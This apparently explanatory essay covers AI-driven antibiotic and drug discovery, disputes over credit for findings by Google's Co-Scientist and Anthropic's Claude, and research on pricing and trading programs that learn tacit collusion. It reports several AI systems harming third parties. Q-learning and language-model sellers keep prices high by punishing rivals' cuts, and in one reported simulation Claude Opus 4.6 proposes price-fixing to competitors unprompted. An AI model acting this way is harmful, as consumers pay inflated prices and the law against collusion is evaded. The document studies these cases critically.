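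The model was a directed message-passing network, as *Machine Learning in Antibacterial Drug Design* explains. It treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and chemical bonds as the lines between them. For each bond, in each direction, it keeps a list of numbers $h_{vw}$ that at first describes only the atom $v$ and its bond to the atom $w$. It then updates every list several times:

$$h_{vw}^{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(h_{vw}^{0} + W \sum_{u \in N(v)\setminus w} h_{uv}^{t}\Big)$$

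The sum runs over the neighbours of $v$ other than $w$, $W$ is a table of adjustable weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each round brings in information from one bond further away, so after a few rounds the lists describe whole fragments of the molecule. The network adds up the lists, combines the total with some standard chemical properties, and produces the probability that the molecule will stop *E. coli* from growing. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the measurements. This is ordinary prediction, without rewards or trial and error. Researchers then search for candidates by applying the trained network to a long list of untested molecules.

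The first list was a library of 6,111 compounds, mostly drugs that companies had developed for other purposes. Stokes and colleagues tested the 99 with the highest scores, and 51 of them stopped *E. coli* from growing, a success rate about ten times that of the training set. They then looked for compounds that did not resemble known antibiotics. One was an experimental drug for blocking the human enzyme c-Jun N-terminal kinase, and they renamed the drug halicin. In a second search, they scored more than 107 million molecules from an online catalogue and found eight more antibacterial compounds. Two of these were potent against many kinds of bacteria and overcame several common forms of resistance.

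Many antibiotics block one part of a bacterium's machinery, such as an enzyme that builds its cell wall. Halicin instead collapses the difference in acidity across the cell membrane, which supplies part of a bacterium's energy, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs*. In the laboratory, halicin killed the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. *Deep Learning Driven Drug Discovery* reports that it also killed gut bacteria that can destroy carbapenems, antibiotics that doctors reserve for resistant infections. Halicin also worked in mice infected with *Clostridioides difficile* or with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that had resisted every standard drug.

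Halicin is a much stronger case than anything in the sepsis literature, because the network made a definite prediction that an experiment could easily have refuted. But the network predicted only that halicin would stop *E. coli* from growing, and the researchers worked out the mechanism with further experiments. They had also filtered the results for unusual structures, so some of halicin's strangeness reflects their own preference. The structure isn't wholly unfamiliar, either. *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that two older antibiotics, nitrofurantoin and metronidazole, also have a nitro group attached to a five-membered ring. The new finding was that this compound works against bacteria, which a chemist who had thought to test it could have discovered in a day.

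### Antibiotics that no catalogue contains

A network that scores a catalogue of compounds can find only what is in the catalogue. In August 2025, Aarti Krishnan, James Collins and colleagues, also at MIT, reported in *Cell* that they had used generative programs to design antibiotics from scratch. The programs built some designs around a chemical fragment that looked promising against gonorrhoea, and created others, aimed at the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, without a required starting fragment. They produced more than 36 million candidates, which other models filtered by predicted activity, toxicity and resemblance to existing antibiotics.

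The team had 24 of the designs made, and seven killed bacteria. The best two, NG1 and DN1, reduced infections in mice. NG1 worked against drug-resistant gonorrhoea, and DN1 worked against MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists many antibiotics. The work was severely limited because a program can design molecules that no chemist knows how to make. Of about 80 shortlisted designs against gonorrhoea, suppliers could make only two.

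These studies also address a known weakness of older methods. According to *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*, conventional models often fail on structurally new compounds, which doctors need most as resistance spreads. Laboratory results for unfamiliar molecules are therefore better evidence than a high score on molecules similar to the training set.

None of these antibiotics appears to have reached a clinical trial, six years after halicin. A compound that kills bacteria in a dish may be poisonous at the dose a patient would need, or the body may break it down too quickly. Tests in mice reveal some of these problems, but many drugs that work in mice fail in people. So far the programs have made it faster to find candidates, but the slow search for candidates was only one of the reasons new antibiotics are rare.

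### Rentosertib's first trial in patients

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Many treatments for the disease that looked promising in the laboratory have failed in patients. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose what the drug should act on and to design the molecule. Feng Ren and colleagues describe both steps in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024).

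Researchers found the target with a platform called PandaOmics, whose models were trained on patients' genetic and other biological data, scientific papers and trial results. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* explains that the developers cut off the data at a set date and trained the models to predict which targets would attract interest. The researchers then filtered the candidates for proteins that a small molecule could block and that were new enough to patent. This led them to TNIK, an enzyme biologists already knew but nobody was treating as a target in this disease.

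A second program generated molecules to fit the part of TNIK where the enzyme binds ATP. The design had to form a hydrogen bond at a specific point and fill a deep pocket next to it with a water-repelling group, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Getting from the chosen target to a molecule ready for formal safety studies took about 18 months, and a first trial then tested it in 78 healthy volunteers.

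The phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, in addition to their usual medicines. Its main endpoint was safety, measured by the share of patients who had at least one adverse event. Such events occurred in 12 of 17 patients on placebo and 15 of 18 on the highest single dose, 60 mg once a day. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

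A secondary result attracted more attention. Patients on 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 ml in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, while those on placebo lost 20.3 ml. The 95 percent confidence intervals were 10.9 to 185.9 for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo, which correspond to standard errors of about 44.6 and 48.9. A rough interval for the difference between the groups is therefore:

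$$(98.4 + 20.3) \pm 1.96\sqrt{44.6^2 + 48.9^2} \approx 119 \pm 130$$

That range runs from a loss of 11 ml to a gain of 248 ml, so chance could explain the whole difference. This dose also had the best result of the three tested, so its average is more likely to be inflated by chance. Twelve weeks is also a short time in a disease that progresses over years.

The trial was a reasonable first step and justifies a larger one. A separate phase 2a trial in the United States has a planned enrolment of 60, which would still be small. In October 2026, *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* still described a possible milestone "if its efficacy is confirmed".

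### Google's Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

Co-Scientist is a research assistant that Google built from several copies of its language model Gemini. A scientist describes a goal, and the copies propose hypotheses, criticise them, and rank them in a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, report that the rankings improve the longer the system works. The system produces these rankings itself, so outside judgements are more informative. Experts ranked its answers on 11 research goals against those of three other language models, and Co-Scientist had the best average rank. But that average was 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst, which is only slightly better than the 2.5 that random ranking would give.

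Its drug suggestions are easier to assess. The researchers asked for existing compounds that nobody had tried against acute myeloid leukaemia, even in the laboratory, and specialists chose three to test. One of them, KIRA6, halved the viability of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar and that of non-cancerous cells at 180 nanomolar. Two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough for those would have harmed the non-cancerous cells first. Gottweis and colleagues call the 18-fold gap in the first line promising and present the experiments as an early check, which is about right. The system rated the idea as only moderately novel because other researchers had already tried blocking the same target in this cancer.

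The system's most famous result concerns cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI travels in a particle like that of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The particle has a shell to hold the DNA and needs a tail to attach to a bacterium and inject the DNA. In 2023, a team at Imperial College London showed that cf-PICIs make their own shells but no tails. The team wanted to know how cf-PICIs still turn up in more than 200 bacterial species. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* explains that they take tails from unrelated phages. The tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter, so a new tail gives a cf-PICI access to new species.

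The team had confirmed this but not published it when Google offered them a trial of Co-Scientist. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that the question was appealing because testing a machine's hypothesis can take decades, whereas here the answer was already known and supposedly unpublished. Within two days, the system returned five ranked explanations, and the first was the one the team had spent years proving. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* recounts that José Penadés, who co-led the work, was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google told him it did not.

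However, much of the answer was already in print. A New Scientist report, quoted in the discussion under Slashdot's *Google's AI co-scientist solved a 10-year superbug problem in two days*, noted that the team's own 2023 paper had described how these elements steal phage tails, and that the system had received this paper. Penadés himself told the magazine, "Everything was already published, but in different bits." At the time of the 2023 paper, the team believed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also use tails floating outside the cell. The missing step was therefore to drop a restriction, and a program that had never applied it would reach the answer without any insight.

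Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) presents the other side. The result was confidential because of a pending patent, so the system could not have read it, and the team supplied only the research question, an introduction and a list of references. This is a good reply to the suspicion that someone leaked the answer, but a weaker one to the point about earlier papers, because the list of references could have led the system to them. The people who wrote the introduction also knew the answer, and may have unintentionally included the background that leads to it and left out the dead ends that had occupied them for years.

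Connecting published facts is still useful. Penadés's team had read the same papers and written some of them, and still needed years to reach the finding. The 2026 paper's statement that Co-Scientist "independently recapitulated" the finding is fair if "independently" means without the unpublished result, but would be misleading if it meant without the earlier discovery that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. By the standard used for the AI Clinician and OVISS, this is a rediscovery, though an unusual one because only the original discoverers knew about the finding.

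### The enzyme system in Anthropic's announcement

On 23 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model had found a previously unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". This was the first result from a biology laboratory that the company had formed that spring.

About 950 copies of the model Claude spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They collected more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One copy noticed that some phages had a row of short, repeated DNA sequences next to a gene for a reverse transcriptase and a gene for a protein of unknown function.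 The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic named the new system ART.

Earlier studies had already identified the reverse transcriptase, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes. Only the repeats and the extra protein were claimed as new. Anthropic's scientists looked at data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria and found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and saw the same result. They did not show that the enzyme is active or what the system does, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. The results appeared as a preprint, before peer review.

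Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, Mestre said the group found the sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons", but had not published them in a journal or as a preprint. He had given Claude access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. He told Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) that the overlap went beyond similar protein families to the same genes in the same viruses.

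In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre accepts that he has no proof that his material was used. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew about the sequences and steered the model towards them with data they had prepared, but he hasn't presented proof of that either. His more modest objection, that "autonomous" describes only part of the work, is harder to dismiss, because people chose a narrow question about one kind of enzyme and experts had already processed the data.

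If Mestre's account of 2022 is accurate, practitioners had already found ART, so it is not new in the sense used for the other cases here. Anthropic could still be the first to make it public, and scientists usually assign credit on that basis. Neither fact would show whether Claude found it unaided.

### What would show that a program had the idea

A close match between two findings feels like strong evidence of copying, but its strength depends on how likely the match would have been without any copying. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

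$$\frac{P(\text{copied}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{independent}\mid\text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{copied})}{P(\text{independent})} \times \frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{copied})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{independent})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts with odds of 1 to 20 that private material reached the program. A program that had copied would be sure to produce the match. If the repeats are conspicuous, a program searching the same region of DNA without help might find them half the time. The match is then 1 / 0.5 = 2 times as likely with copying as without it, so the odds rise only to 1 to 10. Mestre's group and Anthropic also used the same 2022 experiment to look for the RNA, which makes an independent match more plausible. Stronger evidence of copying would be an odd mistake that both had made, such as putting the start of a gene in the wrong place. If independent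 analysts would share that mistake one time in 100, the odds would become 5 to 1 in favour of copying. Nobody appears to have reported such a mistake in this case.

A more direct test would be for Google to repeat the cf-PICI question without the 2023 paper, removing it from both the material supplied and the sources the system can look up. If the system no longer produced the right hypothesis, that would mean it had relied mostly on the paper. The paper may also have been in the underlying model's training data, though, so a clean test needs a model whose training data end before the paper appeared.

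That is difficult for ART because Mestre had been working with Anthropic's models for about three years, and a version trained before he began would probably be too weak for the search. The practical alternative is for an outside auditor to search Claude's training data for his sequences, his drafts and the word "jumbotron", and to read the complete logs of what the 950 copies received and opened. Anthropic's denial may well be true, but only the company can check it at present. The logs would also show how much the scientists' instructions narrowed the search.

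What Mestre's group knew in 2022 is easier to establish, because dated files and emails could show it. In future, researchers who want to protect an unpublished idea can publish a cryptographic hash of their manuscript, a short code computed from the file. The code doesn't reveal the contents, but anyone who later receives the file can use it to confirm that the file existed when the hash was published.

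A program's own search for earlier work can't replace this evidence, because an idea it reports as new may have appeared somewhere it didn't look. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist relies on open-access literature and may miss important papers behind paywalls, and no search would have found Mestre's unpublished thesis.

The cf-PICI trial consisted of one question, written by people who already knew the answer. Even a clean result on one question would show little about how often a program produces good ideas. A better test would use many questions whose answers laboratories have confirmed but not published, with background written by people who don't know those answers, and would count misses as well as hits. Specialists from neighbouring fields would get the same material. If most of them reached the answer in an afternoon, the program would deserve credit for speed but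 not for an unusual idea.

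## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

It was hard to tell how much of Co-Scientist's hypothesis came from the people who framed the question. There is much less doubt about the source of a pricing program's strategy when the program starts with random choices and learns only from prices and profits. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two such programs compete for the same customers. The programs could not communicate and were instructed only to earn profit, yet they learned to charge well above the competitive price.

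Economists call high prices collusion only when each firm keeps its price high because the others would punish a cut. Collusion without an agreement is tacit, and competition law mostly tolerates it. The dispute about pricing programs is therefore partly about whether they learn to punish each other's price cuts, and partly about what the law can do if they do.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

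Both programs used Q-learning. In each round, they simultaneously chose one of 15 prices each. The state was the pair of prices from the previous round, so each program had 15 × 15 = 225 states and a table of 3,375 values to learn. Each program's reward was its own profit. The programs chose entirely at random at first, then experimented less and less.

In the model, a customer buys from one of the two firms or from neither. The share of customers who buy from firm 1 is:

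$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices, and each unit costs 1.00 to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price alone, is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain, where $\pi$ is a firm's average profit, $\pi^N$ its profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ its profit at the monopoly price:

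$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

The profit gain is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. If both programs settle on a price of about 1.78, one of the more common outcomes, each earns 0.322 per potential customer, compared with 0.223 under competition and 0.337 under monopoly. The profit gain is then (0.322 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.87.

The average gain over 1,000 runs of the main experiment was 0.85. Calvano and colleagues also tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, and the average gain was always between 0.70 and 0.90. The result therefore does not depend on a lucky choice of settings, whereas the OVISS result for vasopressin may have.

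### What happened after a forced price cut

When both firms charged 1.78, either could cut its price to about 1.60 and earn roughly 10 percent more in that round by taking customers from the other. To find out why the programs didn't do this, the researchers waited until both had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and then let both continue using the strategies they had learned.

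The other program responded by cutting its own price, from 1.78 to about 1.54 on average, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both programs kept their prices low for a few rounds and then raised them gradually, usually returning to the old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the total discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 percent on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

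After a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next round. This is good evidence of punishment, because programs that were only drifting back to their earlier prices would not first move further away from them.

The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment possible, leaving competitive pricing as the only rational choice, and the programs then priced competitively or nearly so. Programs that could not remember previous prices, and so could not react to a cut, earned only slightly more than competitive profits. When the discount factor was 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, the profit gain fell to 16 percent. Up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding, since the exact competitive price was not among the 15 options.

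Collusion got weaker with more sellers but did not disappear. The profit gain was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four. Older laboratory experiments with people often found tacit collusion between two sellers, rarely among three and almost never among four or more, although some recent experiments have found more collusion. A competitor that entered and left the market at random was the largest obstacle, reducing the gain to below 60 percent.

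### Whether the programs collude or fail to compete

Pricing programs can also set high prices by mistake. In a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learning programs restricted output, and so raised prices, even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Those programs could not have been relying on threats of retaliation, and had instead failed to learn their most profitable strategy.

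Hansen, Misra and Pai describe another way this can happen. If two programs happen to raise and lower their prices at the same time, each loses few customers when it charges more, but only because its rival has become more expensive too. A program that doesn't account for its rival's price will underestimate how much customers care about price, and will charge too much.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes raised a similar objection about programs that update only the value of the price they have just charged. Such a program might try a low price while its rival is also charging little, earn almost nothing, and never try that price again. If the rival later raises its price, undercutting it would be profitable, but the program's estimate for the low price stays low because the program no longer charges it. Both firms can therefore get stuck at high prices without any threat of retaliation.

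Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the difference lies in how the programs explore. Programs that switch prices only when their own estimates favor it can get stuck, whereas those that keep trying prices at random for long enough return to the low price under new conditions. The researchers maintain that the latter learn genuine collusion.

The best support for this reply is a calculation in the 2020 paper. If the high prices were a mistake, a cleverer competitor could exploit them. The researchers worked out each program's most profitable response to the other's final strategy. In about half of the runs, both programs were already using that response. On average, a program was giving up only 0.2 percent of its possible profit, so the high prices would probably have survived a firm's switch to better software. The average loss was larger, at nearly 2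 percent, after prices that had rarely occurred.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows mathematically that prices can also come close to the monopoly level without a threat or a mistake, when both sellers are trying to maximise their own revenue. One seller uses a standard learning program that does at least as well over time as any fixed price would have done. The other chooses its prices to suit that program, and does well by keeping them high. Customers pay too much in all of these cases, but the remedy depends on the cause, because better software would remove a mistake and might make a threat more reliable.

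The programs also learned slowly. At a typical setting, they needed about 850,000 rounds for their behavior to stabilize. That would take eight years if prices changed every five minutes, and more than two thousand years if they changed once a day. No firm would let a program set random prices for any large part of that time.

Calvano and colleagues replied that profits began to rise long before the programs had finished learning, and that a firm could train its program in a simulator before using it. They tested the second idea by pairing each trained program with a new opponent. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent, which suggests that the programs had learned to coordinate with one particular opponent. The gain then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but this is still far too slow for a shop that changes its prices daily. The researchers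 accepted that the time scale was unresolved and that faster methods might behave differently.

### Petrol stations in Germany

A real market is a better test of whether this matters, but firms rarely disclose what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, which have had to report every price change to the authorities in real time since 2013. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap fuel, but it also lets a pricing program detect a rival's price cut immediately.

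Pricing software that learns became widely available to the stations in 2017. The researchers could not see which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, list the four signs they used:

- the number of price changes a day
- how quickly the station responded to competitors
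- how strongly its prices followed the price of crude oil
- how strongly they followed the local weather

The researchers used a statistical test to find the week when each sign of adoption changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this standard, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

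A well-managed station might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons, so comparing adopters with other stations would not isolate the software's effect. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of stations of the same brand that had adopted, since a brand's head office can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, however well each is managed. They estimated that adoption raised margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price) by about 15 percent.

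Margins did not rise at stations with no competitor nearby. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing. Margins in those markets were almost 40 percent higher than in markets where no station had adopted it. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a notice for a talk by Ershov, gives 30 percent, so the size of the increase is less certain than the pattern.

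The pattern is hard to explain without a change in competition. If the software had only become better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should have benefited too. It is also less likely that brands changed something else at the same time, because their isolated stations would probably have shown the effect as well.

In markets where every station had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. A station that expects this gains little from cutting its price. The matching resembles the punishment in the simulations, although a person could have written such a simple rule into the software.

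Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in a draft of the same study, found that margins did not start to rise until about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. They took the delay as a sign that the programs were learning. That is plausible, but even ten price changes a day would give only 3,650 rounds in a year, less than half a percent of what the simulated programs needed. The real software must have learned much faster, been partly trained beforehand, or used rules that its developers supplied.

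The researchers also could not determine whether competing stations bought the same software. If so, the supplier may have coordinated the stations' prices, which is a different problem from two separate programs learning to collude. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anticompetitively.

### Language models as sellers

A language model's training text includes accounts of price wars, so it does not have to learn about them from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices. Each model received past prices and profits, its own earlier notes, and instructions to maximise its long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, but competing models reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds.

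Seemingly harmless changes to the instructions had a large effect on how high prices went. The researchers also examined the models' written plans and found that avoiding a price war helped keep prices up. These plans are weaker evidence than testing the models with a forced price cut, because a model's written reasons may not be the ones that determine its choice.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes other experiments, from 2024, in which firms run by language models divided up a market. The firms repeatedly decided how much of several products to make. They could not message each other, but they came to specialise in different products and so avoided competing. The paper also describes a 2026 study in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of language models that shopped on customers' behalf.

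In a business simulation that the company Andon Labs reported in February 2026, language models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had been told to maximise its bank balance. Without being asked to fix prices, it proposed common prices to its competitors, and they raised theirs.

This answers the objection about learning time, at least for language models. But the vending machines had no real customers and their operators faced no penalties, so we cannot tell from the test how often a model would do this in a real business. Unlike the Q-learning programs, Claude made an explicit proposal in writing, which a competition authority would immediately recognise if two shop managers had exchanged the same emails.

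### An old strategy that nobody supplied

Economists had described collusion sustained by punishment decades before these experiments. In the simplest version, called "grim trigger", a single price cut ends cooperation for good. In Dilip Abreu's "stick-and-carrot" strategies of the 1980s, firms punish a cut harshly for a short time and then return to high prices.

The Q-learning programs never settled on grim trigger. This makes sense, because they kept making random price cuts while they were learning, and under grim trigger any one of those cuts would have kept both programs at low prices for good. They learned something closer to Abreu's version, but with a milder punishment and a gradual return to high prices. By the standard used for tit-for-tat, this is a rediscovery, and an unusually clear one, because the programs had no records of human pricing, list of references or expert's question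 that could have given them the idea. Language models could have got the idea from their training data, which probably included the theory.

The details were new in a limited sense, since each pair of programs developed its own prices and pattern of punishment. When the researchers averaged the strategies of many pairs, they found no recognisable pattern beyond high prices and punishment for deviating from them. Anyone can look up in a program's table what it will do after any of the 225 pairs of prices, but the table alone doesn't show that a low price after a rival's cut is a punishment. The researchers had to force a price cut to show that, much as Ren and Liao had to change a patient's lactate to see how their sepsis policies would respond.

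### Laws that look for an agreement

The main American law against price-fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. European law similarly requires an agreement or a "concerted practice". Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* distinguishes three ways software can be involved, and these laws apply very differently to each.

Existing law clearly covers people who agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In a British case from 2016, two companies selling posters on Amazon had set their programs to undercut every competitor except each other. When the software failed, employees complained to each other by email, which left a clear record.

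Competitors can also use the same pricing service, which may collect confidential information from all of them and recommend a price to each. Lawyers call this "hub-and-spoke" collusion, with the service as the hub. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) lists such cases involving rents, hotel rooms and payments by health insurers.

Separate programs that learn by themselves to keep prices high are the hard case for the law, because their owners have not communicated and may not even know what the programs are doing. Clark and Ershov explain that the law concentrates on communication between people because a high price may have an innocent cause and nobody can inspect the pricing rule in a manager's head. A program's rule can be inspected, so some economists would have the law prohibit certain pricing rules instead. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari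 and colleagues, 2020) calls on computer scientists, economists and lawyers to work out a change of policy together.

Authorities could demand a company's program and test it by forcing a price cut in a simulated market, as the researchers did. It would be difficult to decide which responses to prohibit, because firms in a competitive market also cut their prices when a rival does, and banning this would protect the more expensive firm. The test would have to show that the program also helps raise prices again afterwards, and that it treats a rival's cut as a breach even when the rival's costs have fallen. Calvano and colleagues did not study lasting changes in one firm's costs, and they accept that these might make collusion harder. A ban on threats would also not cover the high prices described in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*.

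In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested that if evidence of collusion through pricing software grew, companies in cases of prohibited behaviour might have to prove that their software had not contributed. The authorities would then not have to interpret the program, but a company might find doing so just as difficult.

### Enforcement in late 2026

American enforcement has concentrated on shared software. On 29 July 2026, a federal appeals court revived *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, a case brought by guests of Atlantic City casino hotels. They say the hotels gave current, confidential data on prices and occupancy to a program called Rainmaker, knowing that their competitors did the same. According to *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026), the hotels allegedly followed Rainmaker's recommendations as much as 90 percent of the time, and prices rose even as occupancy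 fell.

The court decided only that these claims, which nobody has yet proved, could amount to an illegal agreement if true. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing* describes considerable differences between courts, which have generally been more receptive to cases where competitors pool confidential data than to those where a program uses public information or a company's own records. Two programs that watch each other's public prices therefore carry less legal risk, although Calvano and colleagues showed that programs can learn to keep prices high using only that information.

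The US Department of Justice has also pursued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026) reports that a November 2025 settlement stops the company from using real-time, detailed pricing data. A group of states is still suing RealPage and three landlords. In May 2026, Daniel Glad, the department's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, warned that companies could face prosecution over shared pricing tools. In September, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), he told companies to know what data go into their tools and where the results go. He also acknowledged that a criminal case would require proving an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

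The European Commission has made algorithmic pricing an enforcement priority. According to Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices*, the British competition authority has warned that programs which react predictably can weaken competition without an agreement, and that AI agents working for competing businesses may do the same. These warnings do not change what the authority has to prove, and no authority appears to have penalised companies whose programs learned to collude on their own.

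Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 325 has restricted "common pricing algorithms". The statute, as quoted in Mondaq's *Enforcers' Intensifying Focus On Algorithmic Pricing Tools*, defines these as algorithms that are used by "two or more persons" and rely on competitors' data. The definition is broad enough to cover many shared services, but it would probably not cover separately developed programs at two petrol stations, each of which had learned to match the other's price cuts.

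## Trading programs that learn to hold back

A petrol station's pricing program can look up what its competitor charges, but a trading program usually sees only the market price, which moves with the orders of many people it cannot identify. Tacit collusion should therefore be harder in trading, because nobody can easily tell who has stopped cooperating. Yet Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simple learning programs earned profits above the competitive level in both quiet and noisy simulated markets. They did so in the quiet markets by learning to punish each other for trading too aggressively, and in the noisy ones by all making the same mistake.

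The July 2025 version is a working paper that had not gone through peer review, although the *American Economic Review* had asked Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit it. Most of the detailed results below come from a draft they circulated in March 2025.

### Why an informed trader gains by ordering less

In each period, the participants trade a new asset that expires at the end of the period, like an option in its last hours. There are four kinds of participant:

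- Informed speculators, such as hedge funds, know what the asset will be worth when it expires. The main experiments have two, and learning programs play both.
- Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as a need for cash.
- Information-insensitive investors look only at the price. They buy when it is below the asset's average value and sell when it is above.
- The market maker sets the price. It sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who placed them. It tries to avoid ending up with a large holding of its own and to keep the price close to the true value.

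If $\bar v$ is the asset's average value, $v$ its true value this time, $x_1$ and $x_2$ the speculators' orders and $u$ the noise traders' order, the price and each speculator's profit are:

$$p = \bar v + \lambda\,(x_1 + x_2 + u), \qquad \pi_i = (v - p)\,x_i$$

Each unit bought raises the price by an amount $\lambda$, so a speculator who knows that the asset is cheap makes it less cheap by buying it.

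In an invented example, the asset is worth 120 cents more than average, each unit bought raises the price by 1 cent, and the noise traders happen to place no orders.

| | Units ordered | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 40 and 40 | 80 cents | $16.00 each |
| Both hold back | 30 and 30 | 60 cents | $18.00 each |
| One breaks ranks | 45 and 30 | 75 cents | $20.25 and $13.50 |

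When both hold back, each buys fewer units but gains more per unit. Either could then earn more by ordering 45 at the other's expense, so the arrangement is fragile. In HKUST Business School Magazine, Yan Ji explains that people find this kind of collusion hard to keep up because the temptation is constant and they can't easily watch each other's trades.

The study measures profit gain as Calvano and colleagues did, with 0 for competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. In the example, a profit of $17.50 each would score 0.75, although it is only about 9 percent more than the competitive $16. Dou and colleagues report similar figures for the quiet simulated market, with an average gain of about 0.75 and profits about 10 percent above the competitive level.

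### Punishing a suspicious price

The programs used Q-learning. Each based its order on the previous asset's price and value and the current asset's value. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible values and 15 possible order sizes, each had to learn a table of 46,500 numbers. Neither program had information about the other's existence.

In the quiet market, the programs arrived at something close to a "price-trigger" strategy, which economists Edward Green and Robert Porter had described in 1984. Traders following such a strategy hold back as long as the price moves about as far as expected when everyone holds back, which in the example is a rise of about 60 cents. A rise of 75 cents could mean that a trader cheated by buying more, or that the noise traders happened to buy. The traders can't tell which, so they respond by trading aggressively for a while. This deters cheating only if cheating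 is the usual cause of unexpected price moves, so the noise has to be low.

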